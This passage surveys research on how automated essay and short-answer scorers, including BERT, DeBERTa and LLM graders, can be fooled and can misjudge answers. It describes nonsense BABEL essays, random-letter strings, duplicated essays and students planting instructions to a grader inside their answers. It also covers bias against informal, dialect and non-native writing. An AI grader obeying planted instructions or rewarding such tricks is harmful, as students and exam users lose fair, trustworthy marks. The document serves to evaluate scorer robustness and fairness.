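To explain this, they compared each feature of the BABEL essays with the same feature in real candidates' essays that had received similar marks from e-rater, using a statistic that is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For vocabulary sophistication it was 1.00 on all five tasks, because the BABEL essays used rarer words than any of the real ones. A human reader would find this suspicious, but e-rater's formula applies the same weight however extreme the value is. To use invented numbers, if rare words added 0.1 marks for each standard deviation above the average, a strong candidate two standard deviations above it would gain 0.2, while a BABEL essay eight above it would gain 0.8, although no human marker ever gave extra credit for vocabulary like that.

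On four of the five tasks, the same statistic for the new coherence feature was between 0.22 and 0.59, so many of the nonsense essays got coherence values typical of real ones. The feature relies partly on transition words, which are common in BABEL's essays.

Cahill and colleagues responded mainly with a detector for BABEL essays. Perelman replied that this solved a nonexistent problem, since no candidate could run BABEL in an exam hall. He had meant BABEL as an extreme demonstration that e-rater ignores meaning. In practice, he worried about coached students who memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he was almost certain that the detector would miss their essays.

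Cahill and colleagues agreed with Perelman that students were unlikely to write anything like a BABEL essay, and that e-rater overrated the ones it scored. They pointed out that in tests such as the GRE a person also marks each essay, and that ETS typically discards the engine's mark when the two are far apart. This protects the candidate's final mark, but it doesn't answer Perelman's complaint about what the engine measures.

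Cahill and colleagues disagreed with Perelman about whether adding a few long, rare words to a real essay would raise its mark. They cite a 2014 experiment by Bejar and others, who replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90% of the marks didn't change. Perelman objects that this means only ten words in a 200-word essay, and a determined student could memorise more than ten. He also quotes other ETS researchers who suggested, but did not test, that memorised passages might explain why e-rater gave essays from mainland China higher marks, on average, than human readers did. The evidence supports Perelman on essays that are entirely nonsense, but it doesn't establish how much a student could gain by adding rare words or memorised passages to a real essay.

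### Nonsense in short answers

A trained content scorer may rely heavily on words and strings of letters, as the prize-winning ASAP systems did. Padding could therefore raise marks even in content scoring, which might reasonably be expected to be safer because a short answer either contains the right idea or doesn't.

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, tested two scorers trained on the ten questions from the 2012 ASAP short-answer competition. One, an older type of system, used short sequences of letters and words plus the answer's length. The other was a neural network, smaller and simpler than BERT, that read an answer as a sequence of words. On real answers, the first had a QWK of 0.67 and the second 0.77.

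The researchers generated 1,000 wrong answers with each of 25 methods. The crudest methods strung together random letters or random words. Others sampled fragments of text, up to five letters or five words long, from either general English or students' answers to the same question. One method listed relevant nouns, so an answer to a question about pandas and koalas might begin "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus". Another shuffled the words of correct answers. The most fluent answers came from GPT-2, an early language model, which continued from the opening words of a student's answer.

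All of these answers should have received 0. On average, the older system rejected about 77% of them and the neural network only 53%, although the network scored real answers more accurately. Shuffled answers did especially well, with up to 60% earning some credit. Text made from students' own vocabulary earned credit from both systems more often than text made from general English.

On its worst question, each system gave credit to more than 90% of the random-letter answers. These marks can't be defended in the way that marks for shuffled answers might be. If a content test ignores grammar, a patient teacher could perhaps find "Pandas eat bamboo" in "bamboo Pandas eat", but random letters have no such meaning to recover. The string in the paper's title got full marks on a chemistry question. Ding and colleagues traced this to pairs of letters such as "ns", "nv" and "kg". "Ns" and "nv" occur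 in words like "constant" and "investigation", which were probably common in good answers, and "kg" is the abbreviation for kilogram.

The letter sequences were there for a good reason. They let the system see that "bambboo" is probably "bamboo", so that a student doesn't lose marks for a misspelling. The same tolerance lets in nonsense that happens to contain the right pieces, and this made the weakness expensive to repair. Ding and colleagues tried several countermeasures:

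| Countermeasure | Effect on generated answers | Cost for real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove letter sequences and single words from the older system | Rejected all answers of most types, but still accepted some made from word sequences | Lower agreement with human marks, and less tolerance of misspellings |
| Add features for sentence structure | Raised the rejection rate by less than 2% | Little to set against so small a gain |
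| Train on shuffled answers marked 0 | Rejected most generated answers | The smallest loss of agreement among the effective changes to the scorer |
| Filter out answers with too many non-words | Worked well on strings of random letters | Held back about 3.6% of real answers |
| Filter out answers with improbable wording | Rejected more than the non-word filter | Held back more than half of real answers |

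In a test with 100,000 answers, a loss of 3.6% would leave 3,600 for a person to check, many of them presumably from the weakest spellers. Ding and colleagues preferred training on shuffled answers, though they say the resulting system was still vulnerable.

The exact rates may not apply to other systems. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Higgins and Heilman tried simpler tricks, such as adding academic words or words from the question, on three of the best open-source systems from the same competition. Some systems were far easier to fool than others, and nobody could have predicted which from their designs alone.

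### Why neural scorers are overstable and oversensitive

Singla and colleagues studied what neural essay scorers base their marks on. They tested three models on about 100 essays from each of the eight ASAP essay sets. One model was based on BERT, and the other two, SkipFlow and a memory network, were specialised designs from 2017 and 2018. All three agreed well with human markers, with average QWKs between 0.74 and 0.78.

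To see where a mark came from, they used a method called integrated gradients, which divides the mark among the words of the essay. It starts from an empty input b, turns it gradually into the essay x, and records how strongly the mark F responds to each part along the way:

contribution of part i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α goes from 0 (the empty input) to 1 (the complete essay). The contributions add up to the difference between the essay's mark and the empty input's mark, so a word with a contribution near zero had almost no influence on the essay's mark.

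Most words had very little effect on the marks. The researchers deleted words from the essays, starting with those that contributed least. The BERT model's QWK stayed at or above 95% of its original value after a quarter of the words were deleted, and the other two models' did so after even more were deleted. Removing 40% of the words changed the memory network's marks by less than 1%. The shortened essays were often ungrammatical because the deleted words came from all over the text.

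Word order mattered little too. Shuffling the sentences changed marks by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT, and about half of the marks that changed went up. Shuffling individual words gave similar results. In one example, the researchers kept only the most influential 40% of an essay's words and shuffled them. The three models gave the result 26, 15 and 5 out of 30, compared with 25, 16 and 4 for the original. Singla and colleagues concluded that the models treated an essay much like a bag of words, although BERT, at least, can represent grammar and context.

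None of the training essays had its sentences in random order, so a model could ignore the order without making more errors in training. If a few dozen words were enough to predict the mark, using anything else would have reduced those errors very little.

Relying on a small number of words also makes a model oversensitive. Adding a few influential words can change the mark a great deal, even though changing the other words has almost no effect. Singla and colleagues found that adding three words to a 350-word essay could move the mark by half of the scale. Many of these influential words were rare in the training essays and had appeared mostly in essays with one particular mark, so the model had learned a coincidental link between the word and the mark.

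They also asked two experienced language-test raters to compare 50 altered essays of each kind with the originals. For every overstability test except the one that swapped in similar words, both raters said the mark should fall. This is useful because the other experiments mostly lack such a check.

Unlike Perelman, Singla and colleagues found no evidence that obscure vocabulary raised marks. In the three models, showy words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered an essay's score, while more familiar ones such as "celebration" raised it. The two findings are compatible because ETS's designers had built a feature for rare words into e-rater, whereas these models had to learn the value of such words from school essays, which can't have contained many examples.

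### Duplicated essays and a fine-tuned model

Ravindran and Choi's experiment at ETS shows most clearly how a trivial trick can greatly raise a score. They altered every test essay in seven ways and had their DeBERTa model (QWK 0.87) re-mark the altered essays from 1 to 6.

| Change to the essay | Average change in mark |
|---|---|
| Words scrambled | −2.10 |
| Blocks of text between line breaks shuffled | −0.06 |
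| Ten words typical of low-scoring essays added | −0.13 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Short paragraph of fancy nonsense added | −0.05 |
| Whole essay duplicated | +0.93 |
| Whole essay tripled | +1.28 |

After rounding, nearly 80% of the duplicated essays gained at least one mark, and about 10% gained two. When the essay text appeared three times, about half gained one mark and 40% gained two. Very few essays lost marks, so a student who tried this would have run little risk of a lower score from the model.

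The gains depended on how good the essay was to begin with:

| Human mark | Duplicated | Tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 | +1.12 |
| 2 | +0.91 | +1.42 |
| 3 | +0.99 | +1.49 |
| 4 | +1.04 | +1.33 |
| 5 | +0.78 | +0.71 |
| 6 | +0.27 | +0.01 |

An essay worth 3 gained almost a full mark from one extra copy and about a mark and a half from two. Ravindran and Choi point out that many decisions depend on this part of the scale, where an "adequate" essay becomes a "proficient" one. Essays worth 6 gained little, at least partly because the model's training marks stopped at 6.

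The model was doing more than counting words. A scorer that only counted words would add twice as much for two extra copies as for one, apart from the effect of the maximum score. The second extra copy added much less than the first, and for essays worth 5 or 6 it took away some of the gain. The longest essay had 1,902 tokens and the model's limit was about 24,500, so all three copies fit. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to associate length with quality over the range of lengths in its training essays, and that three copies of a long essay exceeded that range.

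Duplication probably works so well because the text otherwise looks normal. Each sentence is on topic, makes sense beside its neighbours and has the same quality as before. The added vocabulary was out of place, and Ravindran and Choi suggest that the model recognised this, which would explain why the extra words didn't help. But they tried only one nonsense paragraph of 26 words, a much weaker test than BABEL, which supplies an entire essay of such sentences.

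The small effect of shuffling blocks of text should also be interpreted cautiously, because line breaks usually separate paragraphs. Each paragraph therefore stayed intact, and an essay written as a single block wouldn't have changed at all. Still, the order of paragraphs in a persuasive essay is part of the argument, and a drop of 0.06 suggests that the model was barely sensitive to it.

Scrambling the words, by contrast, lowered the score of an essay worth 6 by more than four marks on average, so this model clearly wasn't treating essays as bags of words. This differs from Singla and colleagues' results. DeBERTa is newer than BERT and handles the relative positions of words differently, and here it was trained on over 15,000 essays, compared with fewer than 2,000 in each ASAP set. Either the design or the amount of training data could explain the difference, but nobody has varied them one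 at a time.

An earlier study by Lottridge and colleagues (2021) compared BERT with classical scoring engines. According to *Automated Essay Scoring Using Large Language Models*, it found that BERT was not robust to gamed essays, random shuffling or BABEL essays. The DeBERTa model's apparently better results on the last two are not directly comparable, because "shuffling" covers very different tests, as the gap between 2.10 and 0.06 shows, and the nonsense test added only one paragraph to the end of a real essay, whereas a BABEL essay is nonsense throughout.

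The effect of duplication is also hard to compare across the two models, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. If an essay already reaches that limit, a standard BERT scorer cuts off the second copy and gives the same mark as before. It would seem robust to duplication only because the duplicate was cut off, and it would also ignore the end of an essay without duplication that exceeds the limit.

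These studies leave it unclear whether neural models are easier to fool than the engines they replaced. Ding and colleagues' network did worse than the older system tested alongside it, but e-rater, also an older engine, gave high marks to meaningless essays. Ravindran and Choi call their work preliminary because it covers one model. No human readers marked their altered essays, but this matters little for duplication, which a human reader is unlikely to reward.

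### LLM graders

A capable LLM grader can recognise that the second half of an essay repeats the first, so duplication can lower marks rather than raise them, as it did in Walsh and Ivan's LLM-based system.

Fluent but empty writing is probably the greater danger. Mark schemes include qualities such as clear organisation and developed ideas, which polished padding can resemble. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* cites two studies from 2024 in which LLM graders tended to reward surface fluency over deeper reasoning. Today's much more capable models may be better at telling the two apart, but capability alone doesn't guarantee it. Students can also try to raise their marks by putting instructions to the grader in their answers, a risk that the same paper, on Estonia's national exams, set out to evaluate.

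## Equally good answers that receive different marks

A scorer that gives credit for superficial features can also underrate a good answer that lacks them. The students who lose marks this way have usually written ordinary answers. They may have misspelled a word, written plainly, or learned English as a second language.

### The invariance condition

Two answers that are equally good on the construct should get the same mark. If q is the mark an answer deserves and m is the machine's mark, then for any answers x and y:

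if q(x) = q(y), then m(x) = m(y)

A scorer should give equally good answers the same mark. Mathematicians call this kind of condition an invariance, and a scorer that breaks it is oversensitive. The answers can come from two students, or they can be one student's answer before and after a change that shouldn't affect the mark, such as corrected spelling in a science test.

No scorer, human or machine, meets the condition exactly. It helps to split the machine's mark into parts:

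m(x) = q(x) + s(x) + e

Here s(x) is the error that the scorer makes on this text every time, and e is an error that changes from one run to the next. Two equally good answers with different wording can have different values of s. If people who share a first language tend to write in ways that lower s, the group loses marks. When an LLM grader marks the same text twice, q and s stay the same, so any difference between the marks comes from e. Averaging the marks over many runs makes e small but doesn't change s.

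### Two correct answers about topaz

One question in SciEntsBank, a public collection of pupils' short science answers, shows a chart of scratch tests and asks how hard topaz is compared with other minerals. The reference answer begins "Topaz is the hardest because none of the tools could scratch it", and adds that the tools could scratch the others. One pupil wrote that topaz is "harder than all of the other minerals" because "it cannot get scratched by none of the scratching materials", whereas the other minerals could be scratched. A classmate who wrote the reference answer word for word would be making the same points in very different words.

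The simplest content scorers count the words that an answer shares with the reference. The quoted part of the reference has 11 different words, and the pupil's answer contains six of them ("is", "the", "because", "none", "of" and "it"), none of which has anything to do with minerals. An invented wrong answer, "Topaz is the softest because all of the tools could scratch it", contains nine of the 11, so a scorer that counts shared words would rank it above the correct one. Comparing short sequences of letters helps the pupil, since "scratched" contains all of "scratch" and "harder" begins like "hardest", but the wrong answer still does well.

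*The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring* distinguishes such similarity-based methods from instance-based ones, which learn from answers that people have already marked. An instance-based scorer could give both correct answers full marks if enough earlier pupils had written "harder than" and "scratched" and received full marks. It could make little use of the phrase "scratching materials" if no earlier answer contained it. The mark for a correct answer therefore depends partly on how many earlier pupils worded it the same way.

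Before fine-tuning, a model has already learned something about which words have related meanings, so it can apply what it learns from marked answers that use "tools" to answers that use "materials". The pupil's double negative is harder for the model because its literal meaning is the opposite of what the pupil intended, and the training answers may contain few like it.

An LLM grader receives the reference and the pupil's answer together. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave this answer to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. The model interpreted the double negative as a teacher would, marking the answer correct and explaining that, according to the pupil, none of the tools could scratch topaz.

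### Synonyms and paraphrases

Deng and colleagues also tested the grader on answers they had altered with software. The software swapped words for synonyms, added typing errors, imitated the mistakes of a text scanner, inserted extra words or paraphrased the whole answer. The researchers then compared the grader's verdicts with the human labels for the original answers. Synonyms reduced agreement the most. Typing errors, scanning errors and extra words reduced it less, and paraphrasing barely changed it.

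A grader that can cope with a reworded sentence should also cope with a few reworded parts of it, so the more likely explanation is that many of the synonyms weren't really synonyms. In one question about an electrical circuit, the reference answer was "The motor will run", and a pupil had correctly written "The motor will go on". The software changed this to "The alarm will go off", which the grader rejected, as any teacher would have.

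The swaps turned the topaz answer into near-gibberish, with phrases like "none others them same materials". The grader rejected this too, which is defensible, but its stated reason was that the pupil had named quartz, a word that doesn't appear in the altered answer. Deng and colleagues discuss both cases and acknowledge that the swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar.

The quality of the answer, q in the invariance condition, had fallen, so a lower mark may have been correct, but the experiment counted every lower mark as a mistake. Only two cases are described in detail, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from oversensitivity unless a person re-marks the altered answers.

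The result for paraphrases is better evidence and favours the grader, but it has limits. The grader agreed with the human labels on only about 76% of ordinary answers, even when choosing just between correct and incorrect, so paraphrasing may have corrected some verdicts and made others wrong. Paraphrasing software also tends to write tidy standard English, so the result wouldn't show how the grader treats untidy answers.

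### Misspelled words

Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017) knew of no study of how spelling errors affect content scorers before their own, *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*. They used the ten ASAP short-answer questions, in which students misspelled about 2.3 words in every 100, with rates from 1.0 to 7.7 depending on the question. The human markers apparently ignored these errors, since the misspelling rate did not correlate significantly with the marks.

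A scorer that uses whole words as features can't easily ignore misspellings, and rare ones are more of a problem than common ones. One student wrote "vineager" in an answer about an acid rain experiment. To such a scorer this is a new word unrelated to "vinegar", so the answer seems to lack an idea that it contains. "Streched", by contrast, appeared 117 times in the answers to one question, which is often enough for a scorer to learn it as if it were a word.

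Horbach and colleagues trained one scorer on words alone and another on words and letter sequences. The scorers' QWKs were 0.66 and 0.68, and correcting the spelling in the test answers changed neither figure, even when people checked the corrections. Agreement fell substantially only when the researchers added many more errors. It fell more for the scorer that used words alone, and more with random errors than with students' real misspellings.

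At the normal rate of misspelling, the overall effect was tiny. But changes to individual students' marks may not show up in QWK, because correcting the spelling might raise some marks and lower others. About a tenth of the answers had at least three misspellings. On these, QWK was 0.62 instead of 0.66, but the scorer got the same proportion exactly right, about 70%, so its wrong marks were probably further off.

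Both remedies have drawbacks. In Ding and colleagues' later study, letter sequences let random strings earn marks. A spell-checker can change the meaning of an answer. When asked how to improve an experiment, one student wrote that the class could have "impared" it. The student clearly meant "improved", but the nearest dictionary word is "impaired".

### Informal and non-native phrasing

LLM graders handle most misspellings easily, but other aspects of style may affect their marks. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models marked every version from 1 to 10. The prompt explicitly told them not to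 take off marks for grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

The essays lost marks anyway:

| Version of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, the largest average loss was 0.40, and most were close to zero. One rewritten algebra answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", which clearly preserved the mathematics. The contrast may be partly an artefact, because both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers.

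The lower essay marks are unfair only if the rewritten versions were still as good as the originals. The researchers meant them to be, but nobody checked, because the human marks applied to each question and not to each version. Putting an argument into slang can make it less precise, but that seems unlikely to justify a loss of almost two marks out of ten when the prompt included an instruction to ignore informality. The instruction probably didn't fully work on these two models. Both date from 2024, and newer models may follow it better.

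### Length, vocabulary and sentence complexity at three universities

The best evidence on recent models and real coursework comes from OpRaise, a 2026 project led from Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI in University Assessment*, 125 psychology students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University volunteered 761 essays from their degrees that lecturers had already marked. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same essays from 0 to 100. The researchers tried 27 prompt designs on a fifth of the essays and used the best one for each model.

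The models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the lecturers' mark for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays. On average, the models also gave several points less than the lecturer to an essay the lecturer had marked at 75, and several points more to one marked at 50. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because an essay with a very high mark has often had some luck with the first. But the models' marks were also less spread out than the lecturers'.

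The researchers then measured four properties of each essay: its length, the variety of its vocabulary, the complexity of its sentences, and how much its ideas connected, judged by features such as linking words. All four had small but statistically significant relationships with the models' marks, and mostly negligible ones with the lecturers' marks. Variety of vocabulary was the best predictor of the models' combined mark and mattered more for Gemini and Claude than for GPT.

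The researchers describe the models as "oversensitive to linguistic features". This use of "oversensitive" is looser than the invariance condition, since nobody altered an essay to see whether its mark would change. Students with a wide vocabulary might also understand psychology better, and the models' marks might reflect this where the lecturers' marks didn't.

Random error in the lecturers' marks weakens every correlation with them, and could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Even if half of the variation in lecturers' marks were random, a true correlation of 0.20 would shrink only to 0.20 × √0.5 = 0.14. The most likely explanation is that the models gave some credit for style that the lecturers did not. To find out how much, someone would have to rewrite the same essays in plainer sentences and mark them again.

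### The same text marked twice

An LLM generates one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model should always choose the most probable token.

*Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) used four OpenAI models to grade 23 students' homework from a machine-learning course five times. The students submitted notebooks, files that combine code, results and written explanations.

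| Model | Students with the same total all five times | Largest gap between one student's totals |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
| gpt-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |
| gpt-5-mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |

The two gpt-5 models couldn't run at a temperature below 1, while gpt-4.1 could run at 0. This probably explains much of the difference, though the models also differ in other ways. Requiring an identical total is also a strict standard, because one changed mark on any question is enough to change the total.

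The OpRaise researchers got steadier results with temperature set to 0. They had each model mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, and 99% of Gemini's marks, 98% of Claude's and 84% of GPT-5.4's were identical.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee the same mark each time, because providers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which token has the highest probability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of LLMs that judge other models' answers, found that GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts flipped 13.9% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.9% of the time at 0.

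The number of labels also affects how consistently a grader marks the same answer, since more labels create more boundaries for an answer to fall near. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer. All ten runs agreed for about 86% of answers when the grader chose between two labels, but for only 54% when it chose between five.

Consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that models scored so consistently across repeated calls, whether right or wrong, that combining the calls was of little use.

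*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared random variation with other sources of disagreement. Twelve models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Differences between runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation in marks, differences in the models' overall severity for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%.

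On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the variation between runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three runs would cut this to 25, but it would not correct a model that consistently marks too harshly.

A model's severity breaks the invariance condition only if the model changes between students, because otherwise every student loses the same amount. Sunkavalli found that marks fell by an average of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to its successor. If a testing company upgraded its model halfway through an exam season, two students could hand in the same essay a week apart and get very different marks.

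### Why a gap between groups doesn't prove bias

If a machine gives one group of students lower marks than another, the groups may really differ in how well they write, for example because their schools differ. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that human markers gave Black students lower marks in an American collection of essays, and that this may reflect inequities in schooling and not just biased markers. A machine that measured writing perfectly would reproduce a real gap. Equal averages don't prove fairness either, because a machine could hide a real difference by underrating the stronger group.

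Automated marks can fall further below human marks for one group of students than for another. Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o at ETS. According to FutureEd, GPT-4o marked 13,121 school essays from 1 to 6, using the same scoring guide as the human markers and without information about the students' race. Its average mark was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the humans. For Asian American students, the gap was about a quarter of a point wider than the overall average.

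This could be bias, but there is another possibility. The Hechinger Report, which cautioned that one study was not proof of bias, raised the question of whether the extra loss had something to do with high achievement. GPT-4o was especially hard on good essays, and gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that humans had given a 5. An invented grader shows what this can do:

machine's mark = 1 + 0.5 × human mark

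An essay with a human mark of 3 gets 2.5 and loses 0.5, while one with a 5 gets 3.5 and loses 1.5. A group with an average human mark of 3.6 therefore loses 0.8 on average, and a group with an average of 4.2 loses 1.1. The second group loses 0.3 more, even though the formula gives the same score to every student with the same human mark. The average losses alone can't show whether GPT-4o worked like this.

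### Comparing students with the same human mark

It is better to compare only students who received the same human mark. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, fine-tuned a model called XLNet on school essays and tested it on 10,356 others. They compared boys and girls whom human markers had given a 1, and did the same for every other mark and for several other groups.

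The remaining gaps were small. Girls scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students scored 0.07 lower than White students. Students still learning English scored 0.10 lower than others, but this gap was not statistically significant. The two significant gaps ran in the same direction as the gaps in the human marks, so machine scoring had slightly enlarged the gaps that human marking produced.

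Even this comparison has a flaw, because human marks contain random error. Consider two students who both got a 4, one from a group that averages 4.5 and one from a group that averages 3. The first student's 4 is more likely to have been bad luck, and the second student's to have been good luck. If r is the share of the variation in human marks that isn't random, the best estimate is:

expected quality = r × human mark + (1 − r) × group average

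Suppose r is 0.75 and two groups' averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. Among students with the same human mark, a perfectly accurate machine would then score the stronger group 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 standard deviations higher. Kwako and Ormerod found gaps of about this size, so those gaps might not be bias. But the human markers may also have been biased, as Kwako and Ormerod point out, and matching students on biased marks would hide that bias.

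### Writers with different first languages

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) studied second-language writers on a larger scale. Gayed had fine-tuned Google's open Gemma 3 model on 480 marked essays, and used it to mark 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

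The gaps were 0.21 to 0.33 on a scale of 0 to 5, which is enough to matter for essays near a boundary. Among essays that human markers had put in the high band, the model gave the same band to 86% of those by German speakers and 52% of those by Japanese speakers. The number of training essays by speakers of each language didn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written about the same number, but the model's marks were relatively low for one group and high for the other.

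Gayed offers two explanations that the data can't separate. The model may respond to features of the writing that shouldn't count, or the European writers may have been better than the East Asian writers in the same band. The bands are wide, and 43% of the European essays were in the high band, compared with 22% of the East Asian ones.

A rough calculation suggests how much the second explanation could account for. Assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve that matches its share of low, medium and high essays, and that a quarter of the variation in the human scores is random. A machine that judged quality perfectly would still produce gaps:

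| Band | Gap that Gayed found | Gap expected from a perfect machine |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.28 |

On these assumptions, real differences in quality could explain nearly all of the gap in the high band and more than half of it in the other two. The rest might be bias, but its size depends on the assumptions. Gayed notes that in an earlier study, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers most. This makes the pattern less likely to be a quirk of one model, but that study used essays from the same collection, so real differences within the bands could have affected both results.

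Several experienced markers could settle the question by re-marking a sample of these essays on the full scale without knowing who wrote them. With enough independent marks per essay, random error would mostly cancel out, and a score gap between equally good essays from two groups would be much stronger evidence of bias.

### Holding the text or the content fixed

Another approach keeps the essay the same and changes only the information given to the model about its writer. Mei Tan and Lena Phalen did this with writing feedback, in a study described by Education Week (2026). They gave four LLMs 600 essays by middle-school students, then submitted each essay 12 more times with added details about the writer, such as race, gender or motivation. *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*, from The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, reports that all four models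 gave more praise when the added details identified the writer as Black.

The essays were identical, so their quality can't explain the difference, but the study measured feedback, not marks. Leaving personal details out of the prompt would remove this problem. It wouldn't help if a grader responds to the language itself.

Researchers can test for that by expressing the same content in two varieties of English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) did this with reward models, which rate a chatbot's possible replies during its training. The models often gave lower ratings to texts in African American Language than to matching texts in White Mainstream English. Their agreement with human preferences was also about 4 percentage points lower on the texts in African American Language. If LLM graders have learned similar preferences, they could underrate good answers in that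 dialect. The double negative in the topaz answer is a regular feature of African American Language and many other dialects.

Direct evidence about marks is scarce. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of research on LLMs in second-language testing, found only nine studies that compared groups of students. The groups had a median size of 34, too small to detect a modest difference reliably, and none of the studies compared speakers of different dialects.

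## Honest answers unlike those the system was built on

An unusual response is an answer unlike those that developers used to build or check a scoring system. It can be excellent, very poor or just odd, and the student may have written it in good faith. The system might still mark it correctly, but high agreement with human marks on ordinary answers is little evidence that it will.

### Five kinds of unusual response

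An automated scorer may fail to credit a correct answer that nobody foresaw. The mark scheme for a science question about wildflowers gives the answer "To attract insects". A pupil who writes "so hoverflies will visit" is right, but if the word "hoverflies" appears in none of the marked answers the scorer was built on, the scorer has no basis for giving credit.

Original and exceptionally good essays cause a similar problem. Suppose a student answers the newspaper task with a letter from the family dog, whose owners spend every evening at the computer. The letter could be very persuasive without stating a position or listing reasons, but an engine that checks for an introduction and three supported main points would find neither.

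Very weak and very short answers give a scorer little to measure. E-rater's formula adds 1 to the number of errors before dividing by the number of words, so a ten-word answer with no errors gets an error rate of 1/10, about the same as a 235-word letter with 23 mistakes.

Off-topic and blank answers are a fourth kind. A student who misreads the question may write a good essay about something else. A blank answer has a word count of zero, so measures that divide by word count can't be calculated. The fifth kind is answers to a question the system has never seen before, all of which are unusual to the system, however ordinary the student's writing.

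### Why the text may not reveal the writer's intentions

Students who try to game the scoring also produce unusual responses, and neither a program nor a person can always tell these from honest ones by reading the text. For example, an essay might contain the same paragraph twice. One student might have pasted in the second copy to make the essay longer. Another might have decided that the paragraph belonged later, copied it there and run out of time before deleting the original.

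Both essays deserve the same mark, since repetition is a fault in each, but only one student deserves an accusation. *Improving performance of automated scoring through detection of outliers* (Foltz, Rosenstein and Lochbaum, 2013), a research report from the testing company Pearson, makes a similar distinction. An essay may fall outside what a model can score because of gaming, inappropriate input, or just because it is a new sort of essay.

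### Typed answers in Texas

Even one-word answers can fail to fit the marking rules. In 2026, content experts in Texas reviewed students' answers to questions on the state's school tests that called for a typed number, word or short phrase. About 27,200 students gained credit on the reading tests, or 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, according to TPR's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*. The state's education agency said that the experts look for answers that don't fit neatly into the original rules. If the correct answer was "first", for example, they might accept "ferst".

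The agency also said its automated scoring engine had not marked any of these answers. Texas uses the engine for questions that need longer responses. The review is therefore evidence about fixed rules for short typed answers, and it doesn't show how often a trained scorer rejects good answers.

It does show that a small share of unforeseen answers can affect many people. The new scores raised the state ratings of some schools and districts, and one middle school in Galveston gained six points. But the review could only raise students' scores, so it doesn't estimate how many wrong answers the rules had accepted. The 1.7% is also a share of exams, each of which contains many answers, so the share of individual answers that the rules misjudged could be much lower.

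### Outside the range of the training essays

A feature-based engine has a more specific difficulty with unusual essays. Its weights are fitted to the training essays, and within their range a straight line often closely approximates how human marks rise or fall with a feature. Beyond that range the engine extends the same line, even though human marks may not follow it. E-rater did this when it gave credit for BABEL's very rare words.

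Foltz and colleagues showed how automated scoring can go wrong on unusual essays, using 559 essays on one question at about late high school or early college level. Half of the essays averaged between 17.3 and 24.0 words per sentence. Human marks rose slowly with sentence length up to about 25 words and then levelled off. A straight line fitted to the same essays overestimated the marks for those with very short or very long sentences.

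Suppose an engine adds 0.02 marks for each extra word per sentence. Among ordinary essays, a difference of five words per sentence changes the mark by only 0.1. But a weak writer might hand in 300 words with no full stops. The engine would count this as one sentence, 280 words longer than the average of about 20, and add 280 × 0.02 = 5.6 marks. On a scale from 1 to 6, the missing punctuation could give that student top marks. A designer who anticipates this problem can prevent it by capping the feature.

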